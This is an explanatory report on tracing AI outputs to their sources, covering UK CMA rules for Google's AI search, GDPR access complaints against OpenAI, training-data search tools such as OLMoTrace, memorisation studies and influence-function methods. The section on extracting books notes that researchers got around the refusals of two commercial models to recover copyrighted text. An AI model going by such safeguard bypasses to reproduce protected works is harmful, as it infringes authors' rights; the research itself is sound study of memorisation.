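The CMA has no test of its own, so it relies on Google to explain how it chooses which content to attribute. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google should publish how it identifies that content, how it monitors accuracy, and what publishers can do about wrong attributions. The pharmacy could read this explanation and report its missing link, but it would not necessarily learn why Google left the link out of that particular answer. Google may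 also withhold commercial information if publishing it might significantly harm its legitimate interests, as long as it tells the CMA what it has withheld and why.

The CMA declined to require a special complaints process, because Google might have to handle complaints from a material fraction of the several billion websites in its index. It pointed instead to the existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and to publishers' ability to withdraw pages they are concerned about. It also dropped an expectation that Google publish figures on how factual its answers are, partly because competitors would not have to do the same. Google must still describe how it measures factuality. The links can also be wrong, and researchers have measured this problem in several AI search products.

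### Opting out where nobody traces

The attribution duty applies only to search, so it doesn't cover Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, even when Gemini answers the same question from the same pages. The CMA based the duty on Google's strategic market status in general search, and it treats Gemini as a service outside general search. In its consultation paper, the CMA explained a similar limit on the duty to provide usage data by saying that competition should encourage Google to inform publishers about its other AI services.

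Publishers' right to opt out is much wider. Paragraph 3 of the CMA's notice requires controls over both training and grounding (Google's term for basing an answer on retrieved content), for Gemini as well as for search. The CMA's first proposal did not let publishers opt out of fine-tuning for the models used in search. Google had argued that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not which current facts to display, but after the consultation the CMA added fine-tuning to the opt-out.

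An opt-out lets a publisher control its content without anyone having to trace outputs. The pharmacy can withhold its pages from future training even though nobody knows whether they ever affected an answer. The protection is incomplete because Google need not remove content that its search models have already learned from, and it may still obtain the pages through lawfully compiled open datasets. The pharmacy also has to decide whether to opt out without knowing how much its pages matter to Google's models, which weakens its position if it wants to negotiate a payment.

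For search, the rule gives publishers some help with that decision by requiring Google to tell them how often their content appears in AI features and how often users click through to it. These figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode but must be separate from those for ordinary search results. Google resisted splitting them further, arguing that users increasingly move between the two features within one search. The pharmacy could learn that its pages appeared 4,000 times last month, but it could not tell from that number whether they shaped the answers.

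### Google's first steps

In March 2026, after the CMA had published its proposals, Google announced that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search. In June, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company would introduce the controls worldwide. The CMA's August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement*, noted that Google was already rolling out parts of the control and some of the extra transparency. Controls for single pages are not due until March 2027.

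Google seemed to have made less progress on the new usage data. A month before the duty began, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google had nothing to announce about adding more AI search data to Search Console, its reporting tool for website owners.

These steps concern opt-outs and usage figures and reveal little about how Google will meet paragraph 8. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to describe in detail its approach to attribution, including any changes it has made. Google's first report covers the six months to 3 December 2026 and is due on 3 January 2027. The public will see a summary or edited version only after the CMA issues a further notice ordering Google to publish one.

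### The EU's right to know where personal data came from

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation whether it is using data about them, and get a copy of that data. If the organisation didn't get the data from the person, Article 15(1)(g) entitles the person to "any available information as to their source". The organisation normally has a month to reply. The article predates today's chatbots and doesn't mention outputs.

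This right works well for run-time inputs. The clinic's patient could ask where the warfarin entry in their record came from, and the clinic could check whether a hospital or a previous doctor had sent it. Since that entry triggered the warning, the answer could lead the patient to the mistake. The law would not require the clinic to show that the entry had triggered the warning, though separate rights to an explanation of a decision may go further.

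Personal data that a model learned in training are harder to account for, and complaints about this began early. In *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, Gawronski (2023) told Poland's data protection authority that OpenAI had violated the right of access of his client, the privacy researcher Łukasz Olejnik.

A better-known complaint followed in April 2024, when noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed one for an unnamed public figure. Its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune that he was that person (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024). ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers about him more broadly. noyb also complained that OpenAI's response to his access request disclosed nothing about the sources of the data.

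OpenAI sent a further reply in June 2024, which noyb still considered incomplete. Much of the dispute is about what "available" means. If it means only what the company has on file, a developer that keeps poor records has little to disclose. noyb argues that companies can and should keep better records. AI News' *OpenAI faces complaint over fictional outputs* quotes its lawyer Maartje de Graaf as saying it was clearly possible to record training data so as to "at least have an idea about the sources of information".

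A developer could meet this modest demand by searching its training data for pages that mention Schrems and telling him which websites they came from. It would not need to work out which page led ChatGPT to the wrong date. The search might not be simple, because people share names and the training data may include thousands of relevant pages. The GDPR's preamble allows for a similar difficulty in the related duty to inform people about data obtained elsewhere. An organisation that cannot give the data's origin because it used various sources should provide general information. OpenAI could argue that its published descriptions of its training data do this, though Schrems would learn almost nothing from a phrase like "publicly available data".

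No regulator has yet decided the point in his case. The Austrian authority first tried to settle the complaint, then concluded in September 2024 that the matter was not its alone to decide. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* case log, Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. In October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the complaint as pending, two years and five months after noyb filed it.

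### When there is no source to name

A second noyb complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The crime was invented, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

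If Holmen asked for the source of this answer, he would need at least two replies. The details about his family might come from a page that OpenAI could find. For the murders, an honest company might have to tell him that there is no particular source, because no document ever accused him of them. News reports about other people's crimes may have made the model more likely to produce the story, but they contain no data about Holmen, so Article 15 wouldn't obviously entitle him to a list of them.

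In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen also treat such statements as new content rather than copies of faulty training data. They ask whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, and suggest that this depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A murder story that includes a man's real name and home town looks factual. If a regulator nevertheless decided that a particular invention was not personal data, the right to know its source would not apply either.

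noyb did not base this second complaint on Article 15. It relied on Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be accurate, and asked Norway's authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. Article 5 lets noyb argue that the statement is false without establishing where it came from. Ireland's regulator took the lead in June 2025 and was still handling the complaint in October 2026.

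### Who can ask for what

In the table, "link" means the connection between input and output that the company itself has to establish.

| Rule | Who may ask | About what | Link required | What excuses the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Principle 3 | A user who generated something | Whether a web address they supply was in the data | None; the user finds the match | It never accepted the code, cannot easily check, would reveal trade secrets, or gives grounds for technical impossibility |
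| Japan, Principle 2 | Someone in or preparing legal proceedings, or their lawyer | Whether a web address they supply was in the data | None; the requester gives grounds for suspicion | The same as under Principle 3 |
| UK, paragraph 8 | Nobody needs to ask; publishers can report errors | Web content in Google's AI search features | "Accurate" attribution, with no fixed test of contribution or support | It took reasonable steps, allowing for user experience, design and source diversity |
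| EU, GDPR Article 15(1)(g) | The person whom the data describe | Where the organisation got the data | None; the right concerns the origin of the data | It has no information available, though how hard it must look is disputed |

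## Can copied text be found in the training data?

Under Japan's code, the café owner had to come across the illustrator's heron herself before she could ask about it, but software can search for copied text. In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of its OLMo models for word-for-word matches with their answers. Liu and colleagues timed it on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens. Searching all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer.

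### Sorting the text in advance

Reading through trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so Ai2 sorts the text once beforehand. It builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. For the sentence "the heron stands on the bank", the list looks like this:

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
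| 1 | 6 | bank |
| 2 | 2 | heron stands on the bank |
| 3 | 4 | on the bank |
| 4 | 3 | stands on the bank |
| 5 | 5 | the bank |
| 6 | 1 | the heron stands on the bank |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the sorted list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. To look up a phrase, the software checks whether it belongs before or after the middle of the list, then repeats this with the half where it belongs. About 40 of these steps are enough to search trillions of tokens.

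*Infini-gram* (2024), which describes the search engine behind OLMoTrace, reports an index size of 7 bytes per token. That comes to about 32 terabytes for the OLMo training data. Liu and colleagues keep the index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disk and run the search on an ordinary cloud server without AI chips.

A single lookup also gives the longest match. Suppose an answer contains "the heron flies". The phrase isn't in the sentence above, but it would sort between rows 5 and 6. Row 5 shares its first word and row 6 shares its first two, so the longest match is "the heron". OLMoTrace repeats this lookup from every token in the answer. It keeps only matches made of whole words within a single sentence, and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

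### One rare phrase and one common one

Suppose the illustrator captioned her drawing "Herons fold their shadows under one grey wing". The caption is in the training data twice, from her own website and from the art-sharing site. Someone asks an OLMo model about herons, and part of the reply is "It is important to note that herons fold their shadows under one grey wing." The first six words match millions of documents, and the last eight match only the two copies of her caption.

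OLMoTrace tells these spans apart by multiplying together the frequencies of the tokens in each one. For simplicity, this example uses words instead of tokens. If each of the first six words makes up one in 1,000 words of the training data and each of the last eight makes up one in 10,000, the opening scores 10⁻¹⁸ and the caption 10⁻³². A low score means that a span is long, made up of rare tokens, or both. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, so if the example sentence were the whole answer, it would keep the caption and drop the opening.

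The score doesn't depend on how often the whole phrase occurs, so OLMoTrace would also keep a famous quotation made up of unusual words, even if it appeared on thousands of pages. OLMoTrace fetches at most ten documents for each span and picks them at random when more than ten match.

In this case it fetches both pages and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing words with the query, especially words that few other documents contain. The query is the user's question plus the model's whole reply, so a page with more text about herons would probably come first. The user sees the caption highlighted in the reply, with the two pages next to it, each colour-coded by relevance.

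Liu and colleagues checked whether the top documents were on topic, using a scale from 0 to 3. A human expert gave an early version an average of 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. The researchers then tuned the system using ratings from GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with the expert's but were slightly lower. The final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. Only 55% of the top five documents scored 2 or more, which counted as on topic. The others shared exact wording with the answer but were about something else or too general.

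Ai2 has since connected OLMoTrace to its Olmo 3 models, which it trained mainly on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) describes asking one of these models for a conference biography of himself. The biography wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about another man, and none of the documents it highlighted were related to Willison.

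### What a match leaves open

An exact search could not have found a source for the false career attributed to Willison, because presumably no document contains it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes or evidence, yet a newsletter from Ai2 (2025) describes OLMoTrace as tracing outputs "back to their source".

The model may have learned the heron caption from either of the two pages, from both, or from near-duplicates elsewhere, like those that survived in the retraining experiment. Finding out whether the illustrator's page made a difference would take methods that estimate its effect on the model. The caption is also a poetic image, and its appearance on two pages doesn't make it true.

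OLMoTrace can still help with checking facts. When an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the model's training data, and the user could look up the web page that contained them. The user then has to decide whether the page is reliable, because OLMoTrace could also show ten matches for a mistake that had spread to ten websites.

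A match also doesn't show which source the model learned the text from. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The model could still complete some passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but these were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. A search that matched them to Coates's book would probably have identified the wrong source.

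### Searching for similar wording

If the model had written "the heron tucks its shadow beneath a single grey wing", an exact search would find only fragments of the caption. It would also miss a French translation of the caption. If the reply used only the idea of a bird putting its shadow away, the two texts might share no wording.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the search to allow replaced, added and missing words. The software represents each word by a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. Given "olympics gold medal", it lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that never occur in the collection. It then extends each remaining word with words similar to "gold", drops combinations that never occur, and continues to the end of the phrase. This pruning is necessary because the number of possible phrases multiplies with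 every word.

SoftMatcha 2 searched 1.4 trillion tokens for phrases of up to ten tokens in under 0.28 seconds 95% of the time. Its index took up 21.6 terabytes, compared with 9.9 terabytes for Infini-gram's index of the same collection, though SoftMatcha 2's figure includes the text itself.

The phrase "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times in that collection. SoftMatcha 2 also found 95,816 occurrences of "olympic gold medalist", which an exact search would miss because one letter differs. But it ranked "olympics silver medalist" above "olympic gold medallist". A looser search therefore finds more real copies but also more phrases with a different meaning.

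Yoneda and colleagues found a modest gain when they used the looser search to look for exam-style test questions that had leaked into the collection. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and the looser search flagged 36 more. They checked the extra 36 by hand, and 29 were real leaks, mostly the same question with different punctuation or the same problem with new numbers. SoftMatcha 2 compares one word at a time, so it can't recognise that "U.S." and "United States" mean the same. It also has a separate collection and separate word representations for each language, so it doesn't link a translation to its original.

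Computer code has a similar problem, because a model can copy a function and rename everything in it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo et al., 2026) combines two kinds of search. The first turns the whole fragment into a list of numbers and quickly picks out the 100 most similar files. The second ranks those files by comparing "fingerprints", short codes computed from small pieces of the text. In a test on 100,000 files with some names replaced by random strings, the combined search did about as well as fingerprints alone for fragments of 30 tokens and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. It also avoids comparing the fragment with every file.

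Gurioli and colleagues left out code that a model had reworked more heavily. Such code might be a transformation of one file or a generalisation from many, so they could not define a single correct source to test against. The bird and its shadow would pose the same problem if dozens of poets had used the image. Searching by general meaning can also favour the wrong texts, and *DataDignity* uses decoy articles to test for this.

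### Matching code in GitHub Copilot

GitHub already uses one form of matching in a commercial product, Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. It checks each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, against an index of all public code on GitHub. Customers can block matching suggestions or receive them with a reference. The reference gives the address of the matching file and any licence GitHub found, so the programmer can credit the author or remove the code.

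GitHub says that less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions produce a match. ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers* quotes the company as saying that it almost never sees a match inside an existing application, where Copilot has surrounding code to work from. The rate also depends on which suggestions GitHub checks. Of those that appear while a programmer is typing, it checks only the ones the programmer accepts and leaves unaltered.

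In an early study of Copilot, GitHub (2021) found about one case of copied code for every ten weeks that a programmer used the tool. In all 41 of the main cases, the code appeared in at least ten different files, and in 35 of them it appeared in more than a hundred. A programmer given a link to one of those files would know that the code was not new, but might not learn who wrote it first.

GitHub searches an index of public code, not the model's training data. The index leaves out private projects and everything hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. This matters little to a programmer who wants to respect a licence, because the licence applies to copied code wherever the model got it. But for an author who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular file, neither a match nor the lack of one is proof.

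### How much of a book can come out

Most answers probably contain little copied text. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had OpenAI models as recent as GPT-6 write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The generated papers shared no more wording with the rest of the real papers than expected by chance, even though some of the real papers were probably in the training data. A few famous books are exceptions, and researchers have recovered some of them almost whole from models.

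Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models that anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. As a check, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained, and the only passages that met the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations.

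By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. The rate varied widely between books. Passages covering 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each had at least a 1% chance of coming out of Llama 3.1 70B word for word. That share was 25% for Meta's older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for the smaller Pythia 12B. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, it was below 0.4% for every model.

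How much of a book a model memorises depends on the developer as well as the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, whereas models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. The measured amount also depends on the length of the prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B and Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low score may therefore mean only that the test was too weak to extract the text.

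Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only closely matching passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they obtained:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
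| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 initially refused, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards, while the other two complied. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results show that some commercial models can reproduce long passages from their training data. A German court has ruled against OpenAI over memorised song lyrics.

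### How long a match has to be

Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they treat it as evidence of memorisation. The illustrator's eight-word caption would not count, even though OLMoTrace would highlight it.

The threshold has already caused a dispute. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after some extra training on other books. According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, that figure counts matching runs as short as five words. Each model received a detailed summary of a passage and tried to write the passage 100 times, and the figure adds up the matches from all 100 attempts. A capable model could produce many such short runs from the names and events in the summary.

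In one of the paper's comparisons, GPT-4o trained on made-up stories instead of real books still scored 19% for *The Handmaid's Tale*. The paper described these results as close to zero, although by the same measure a score of 19% would mean that the model had memorised almost a fifth of the novel. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copies of long passages, up to about 460 words. The note appeared after people preparing copyright lawsuits asked Cooper about using the higher figures as evidence.

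Counting only exact matches misses some copying, because a single changed comma can stop a copied paragraph from matching. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on passages from Wikipedia. They counted 1.42% of the passages as memorised when they required exact wording, and 2.57% when they allowed a few changed tokens.

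### Who can run the search

Liu and colleagues say that OLMoTrace can work with any model if the company running it has access to the full training data. At 7 bytes per token, an index of 10 trillion training tokens would take up about 70 terabytes. Yoneda and colleagues built an Infini-gram index for 1.4 trillion tokens in 61 hours on one large server. A company that can afford to train a model on 10 trillion tokens can also afford to index them, so if it has kept its data, it can't plausibly claim that finding word-for-word matches is infeasible.

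A developer may have other reasons to refuse. Liu and colleagues warn that their tool makes copyrighted, personal and offensive material in the training data easier to find. The developer could show only the web address of each match instead of the text, but over many searches this would reveal the sites it had crawled, and companies have avoided naming such sites in their EU summaries.

Without the training data, outsiders can search public collections, as GitHub does, or test whether a model will reproduce a text they already have. A long enough match can be strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, yet Cooper, Lemley and colleagues got almost none of the novel out of them, so its author could have tested the models and found hardly any sign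 that Meta had used the book.

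## Can the contribution of a training document be measured?

A text search can find the two pages that carry the illustrator's heron caption, but it can't show whether the model would have written the caption without them. A page's contribution is how much the caption's probability changes if the developer retrains the model without that page. Training data attribution methods estimate this change without retraining. Some now run on models with billions of parameters, but the best evidence of their accuracy comes from much smaller training runs than those behind commercial chatbots.

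### Why developers can't retrain for every document

Testing the contribution of each of the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would require one training run per document. At one run a day, that would take almost nine million years.

Even a single retraining without the document can mislead, because random starting settings and shuffled documents make two runs on the same data produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that no method can attribute this variation to the data. The effect of a deletion can therefore mean the average change over many newly trained models, or the change in one particular model when the starting settings and document order stay the same. The illustrator is complaining about a particular model, so an average would not answer her question.

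*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) shows how to control for chance when measuring the effect of a single passage. The researchers made four training runs with each of eight random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. They inserted the passage at step 200 and confirmed that all four runs with the same seed were still identical at step 199. This kind of experiment can establish the effect of one passage, but it is not feasible for billions of them.

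### The influence function

Statisticians found a shortcut in the 1970s. The influence function estimates the effect of deleting an example from the effect of changing its weight very slightly. For a language model, the calculation uses three quantities:

- The *loss* on a text is a number that is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Training lowers the average loss.
- The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one number for each of the model's settings. Each number tells how fast the loss would rise if that setting increased.
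- The *Hessian*, written H, is a table of how each number in the gradient would change as each setting changes. It describes how steeply the loss curves around the trained model.

Suppose training has ended at the settings where the average loss over n documents is as low as possible. The gradients of all the documents then cancel out. If the developer now increases the weight of document z by a tiny amount ε, they no longer cancel, and the settings shift by some amount Δ until they balance again:

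H Δ + ε ∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document, and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Each document has a weight of 1/n in the average, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the loss on the answer q gives the effect on the answer:

change in the answer's loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The score is the answer's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the document's gradient. A positive score means that deleting the document would make the answer less probable. Without the Hessian, the score would show only whether training on the document and training on the answer push the settings in similar directions. The inverse Hessian also accounts for how far each push moves the settings, because even a weak push moves them far where the loss is almost flat.

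A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, which is also its prediction. Its training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to the mean, 5. Without the 8, training would set θ to 4, so deleting the 8 lowers the prediction by 1.

In the formula for estimating this shift, the gradient of the loss on the 8 is 5 − 8 = −3. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The output is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. With four training examples, the estimate is ¼ × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −0.75.

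The formula gets the direction of the effect right but underestimates its size by a quarter, because it uses the curvature from all four numbers when only three remain. With a million numbers, the same error would be one part in a million.

Language models violate the formula's assumptions in more serious ways. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026) that developers rarely train a model until its loss stops falling, and that the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The standard fixes make the formula usable, but the result is then not quite the effect of deleting a document.

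### When two pages state the same fact

Duplicates, like the many pages behind the ibuprofen warning, cause trouble even for exact retraining. Suppose only two pages give the number of nests in a certain heron colony, and a model can learn the number from either:

| Pages in the training data | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| Only the first | 90% |
| Only the second | 90% |
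| Neither | 5% |

Deleting either page alone changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero, although the two together raise the probability by 85 percentage points. Averaging each page's effect over every possible order of deletion would give each a score of 42.5 points. But that requires retraining the model on every combination of pages, and 50 pages have about a quadrillion combinations.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested how well existing methods work when many documents teach the same fact. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that only the documents teaching a fact could explain a right answer about it. They then measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK, a widely used method, found about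 90% of them. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely, fell from 70% to 45%. When the researchers added decoys that copied the format of the question but described other functions, TRAK found almost nothing.

Part of the problem is the choice of loss. If the model gives a token the probability p, the usual loss is −log p, and its gradient is proportional to 1 − p. Once the model has learned a fact well, it gives the token stating that fact a probability near 1, so the token adds almost nothing to the document's gradient and the surrounding words dominate the score. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with decoys and 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient method found 100% of the documents with these changes, up from 1%.

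The repair helps a method find all 50 documents, but deleting any one of them would probably leave the answer unchanged, because the other 49 would still be in the training data. A company could therefore truthfully report that the 50 documents taught its model a fact and that no single document made a difference.

### Sixteen exabytes of gradients

A gradient contains one number for each of the model's settings. For a model with 8 billion settings, at 2 bytes per number, one document's gradient takes up 16 gigabytes. The gradients of a billion documents would take up 16 exabytes, or 16 million terabytes. The full Hessian would be even larger, with an entry for every pair of settings, so nobody computes it for models of this size.

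Engineers reduce the storage needed by compressing each gradient. One common method replaces its 8 billion numbers with 65,536 random mixtures of them. Gradients that pointed in similar directions still do so, approximately, after the mixing. At 2 bytes per number, the compressed gradients for a billion documents take up about 131 terabytes, roughly four times as much as the text index behind OLMoTrace.

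Chang and colleagues built an index of this kind in 2024. It stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages and took up 87 terabytes, or about 4 bytes per number. For their largest model, accuracy was still improving as they stored more numbers per passage, but they stopped there because they ran out of memory.

Computing the gradients also takes a lot of processing, because the model has to go through every document again. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ranking all the training data for a single output would take about as much computation as training the model. A company that stores compressed gradients has to do most of this computation only once.

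### From Koh and Liang to TrackStar

Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted the influence function to neural networks in 2017. In 2023, Roger Grosse and co-authors, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, applied it to language models with up to 50 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and represents its part of the Hessian with much smaller matrices. They searched only a small part of the training data, for a few outputs. TRAK, published the same year, compresses the gradients with a random projection and estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together.

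Chang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in TrackStar and searched all 160 billion tokens they had used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar scales every gradient to the same magnitude because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank near the top.

They also found that a method can do well in a small test and fail in a large one. They scored each method on how highly it ranked sentences that state a given fact, where 1 means that such a sentence always came first. TRAK scored 0.401 when those sentences were mixed with 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. TrackStar scored 0.365 on the larger search.

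### Newer methods and their tests

To test a method's accuracy, researchers often remove some training data at random, retrain a small model, and record how much its loss on a particular text changes. They repeat this many times and calculate the correlation between the real changes and those the method predicted. A correlation of 1 means that the method ranked the changes perfectly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

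MAGIC comes close to 1 in some of these tests. It works backwards through every training step to calculate how a small change in each document's weight would have altered the final output, without assuming that training has reached the lowest possible loss. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that avoids keeping every intermediate state in memory. MAGIC's accuracy falls as researchers remove more of the data because its result, like the −0.75 in the four-number example, is still an estimate based on small changes.

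MAGIC needs three to five times the computation of a training run for each output it explains. If the clinic fine-tuned a small model in an hour, explaining one reply would take three to five hours. For a model that took three months to train, it would take roughly a year on the same equipment. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It analyses combinations of outputs and estimates the individual scores from the results, but this loses much of the accuracy.

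Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, start from a sentence the model has generated and make two altered copies of the model, one more likely to write the sentence and one less likely. They then run every training passage through both copies and rank the passages by how much the loss differs between the two. This avoids computing a separate gradient for each passage when scoring an output, but every new output requires another pass through the whole training set.

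*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a software library that speeds up existing attribution methods, was run on much larger models, with up to 110 billion parameters, using four Nvidia H200 chips. Those runs measured speed and memory use on 512 sequences of text, while accuracy was tested only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

In *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), researchers tested MAGIC on models that they trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Here are the results of all five studies:

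| Study | Model and type of training | Data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom, MAGIC | 2 billion settings; fine-tuning | Three sets of instructions | Retraining without a random 1% | Correlation of 0.97; TRAK and EK-FAC near chance |
| Chen and colleagues, cheaper MAGIC | 92 million; fine-tuning | 2,048 passages | Retraining without a random 1% | 0.39 with a tenth of the backward passes; 0.995 with all of them |
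| Berdoz and colleagues, bidirectional method | GPT-2-style; from scratch | 230 million tokens of Wikipedia | One extra training step on the top 10 passages | Output's probability changed by 78%; by 57% with keyword search |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, dattri-LLM | 124 million to 7 billion; continued training | 512 passages of 128 tokens | Retraining without one passage, for 50 passages | 0.845 on the smallest model; 0.833 for MAGIC |
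| Lee and colleagues, MathaMAGICal | 86 and 152 million; from scratch | 3 billion tokens for the larger model | Retraining without random subsets | 0.17–0.22 for a full run of the smaller model; 0.86–0.99 for 100-step stretches of the larger |

The high correlations come from fine-tuning, from continued training on a few hundred passages, or from short stretches of a longer run. When Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps, numbers in the calculation grew until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth kept the scores within range, but they hardly predicted the effects of retraining. On the smaller model, the correlation had already vanished in a 400-step test, though that test also used smaller batches of data. Commercial models train on thousands of times more text than either of these models did.

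The accuracy tests of dattri-LLM used about 65,000 tokens of data per model. The largest model tested was the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose main training mix is about 90 million times larger than the test data. The library may well reduce the computation needed for attribution at full scale, but these tests don't establish that the scores would be accurate at that scale.

Even the ranking of methods depends on the test. TrackStar easily beat keyword search in Chang's experiment but did no better than a random choice of ten Wikipedia passages in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues. Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models and left out one of TrackStar's corrections. They also counted a passage as influential whether it made a sentence more or less likely. They checked their method by retraining, but only for four generated sentences.

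### Influential documents that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues found the same gap between influential sentences and sentences that state a fact when they searched all 365 million passages of their model's training data. Keyword search put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 85% of questions, compared with 52% for TrackStar. But one extra training step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage chosen by keyword search.

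Some of the passages TrackStar selected fit the idea that influential texts can reinforce expectations about names and likely answers. Its top passage for the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Its top passage for the answer that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was a biography of another Alemayehu. Other selections look like errors, such as the podcast listing it selected for the answer that Cadillac began in Detroit.

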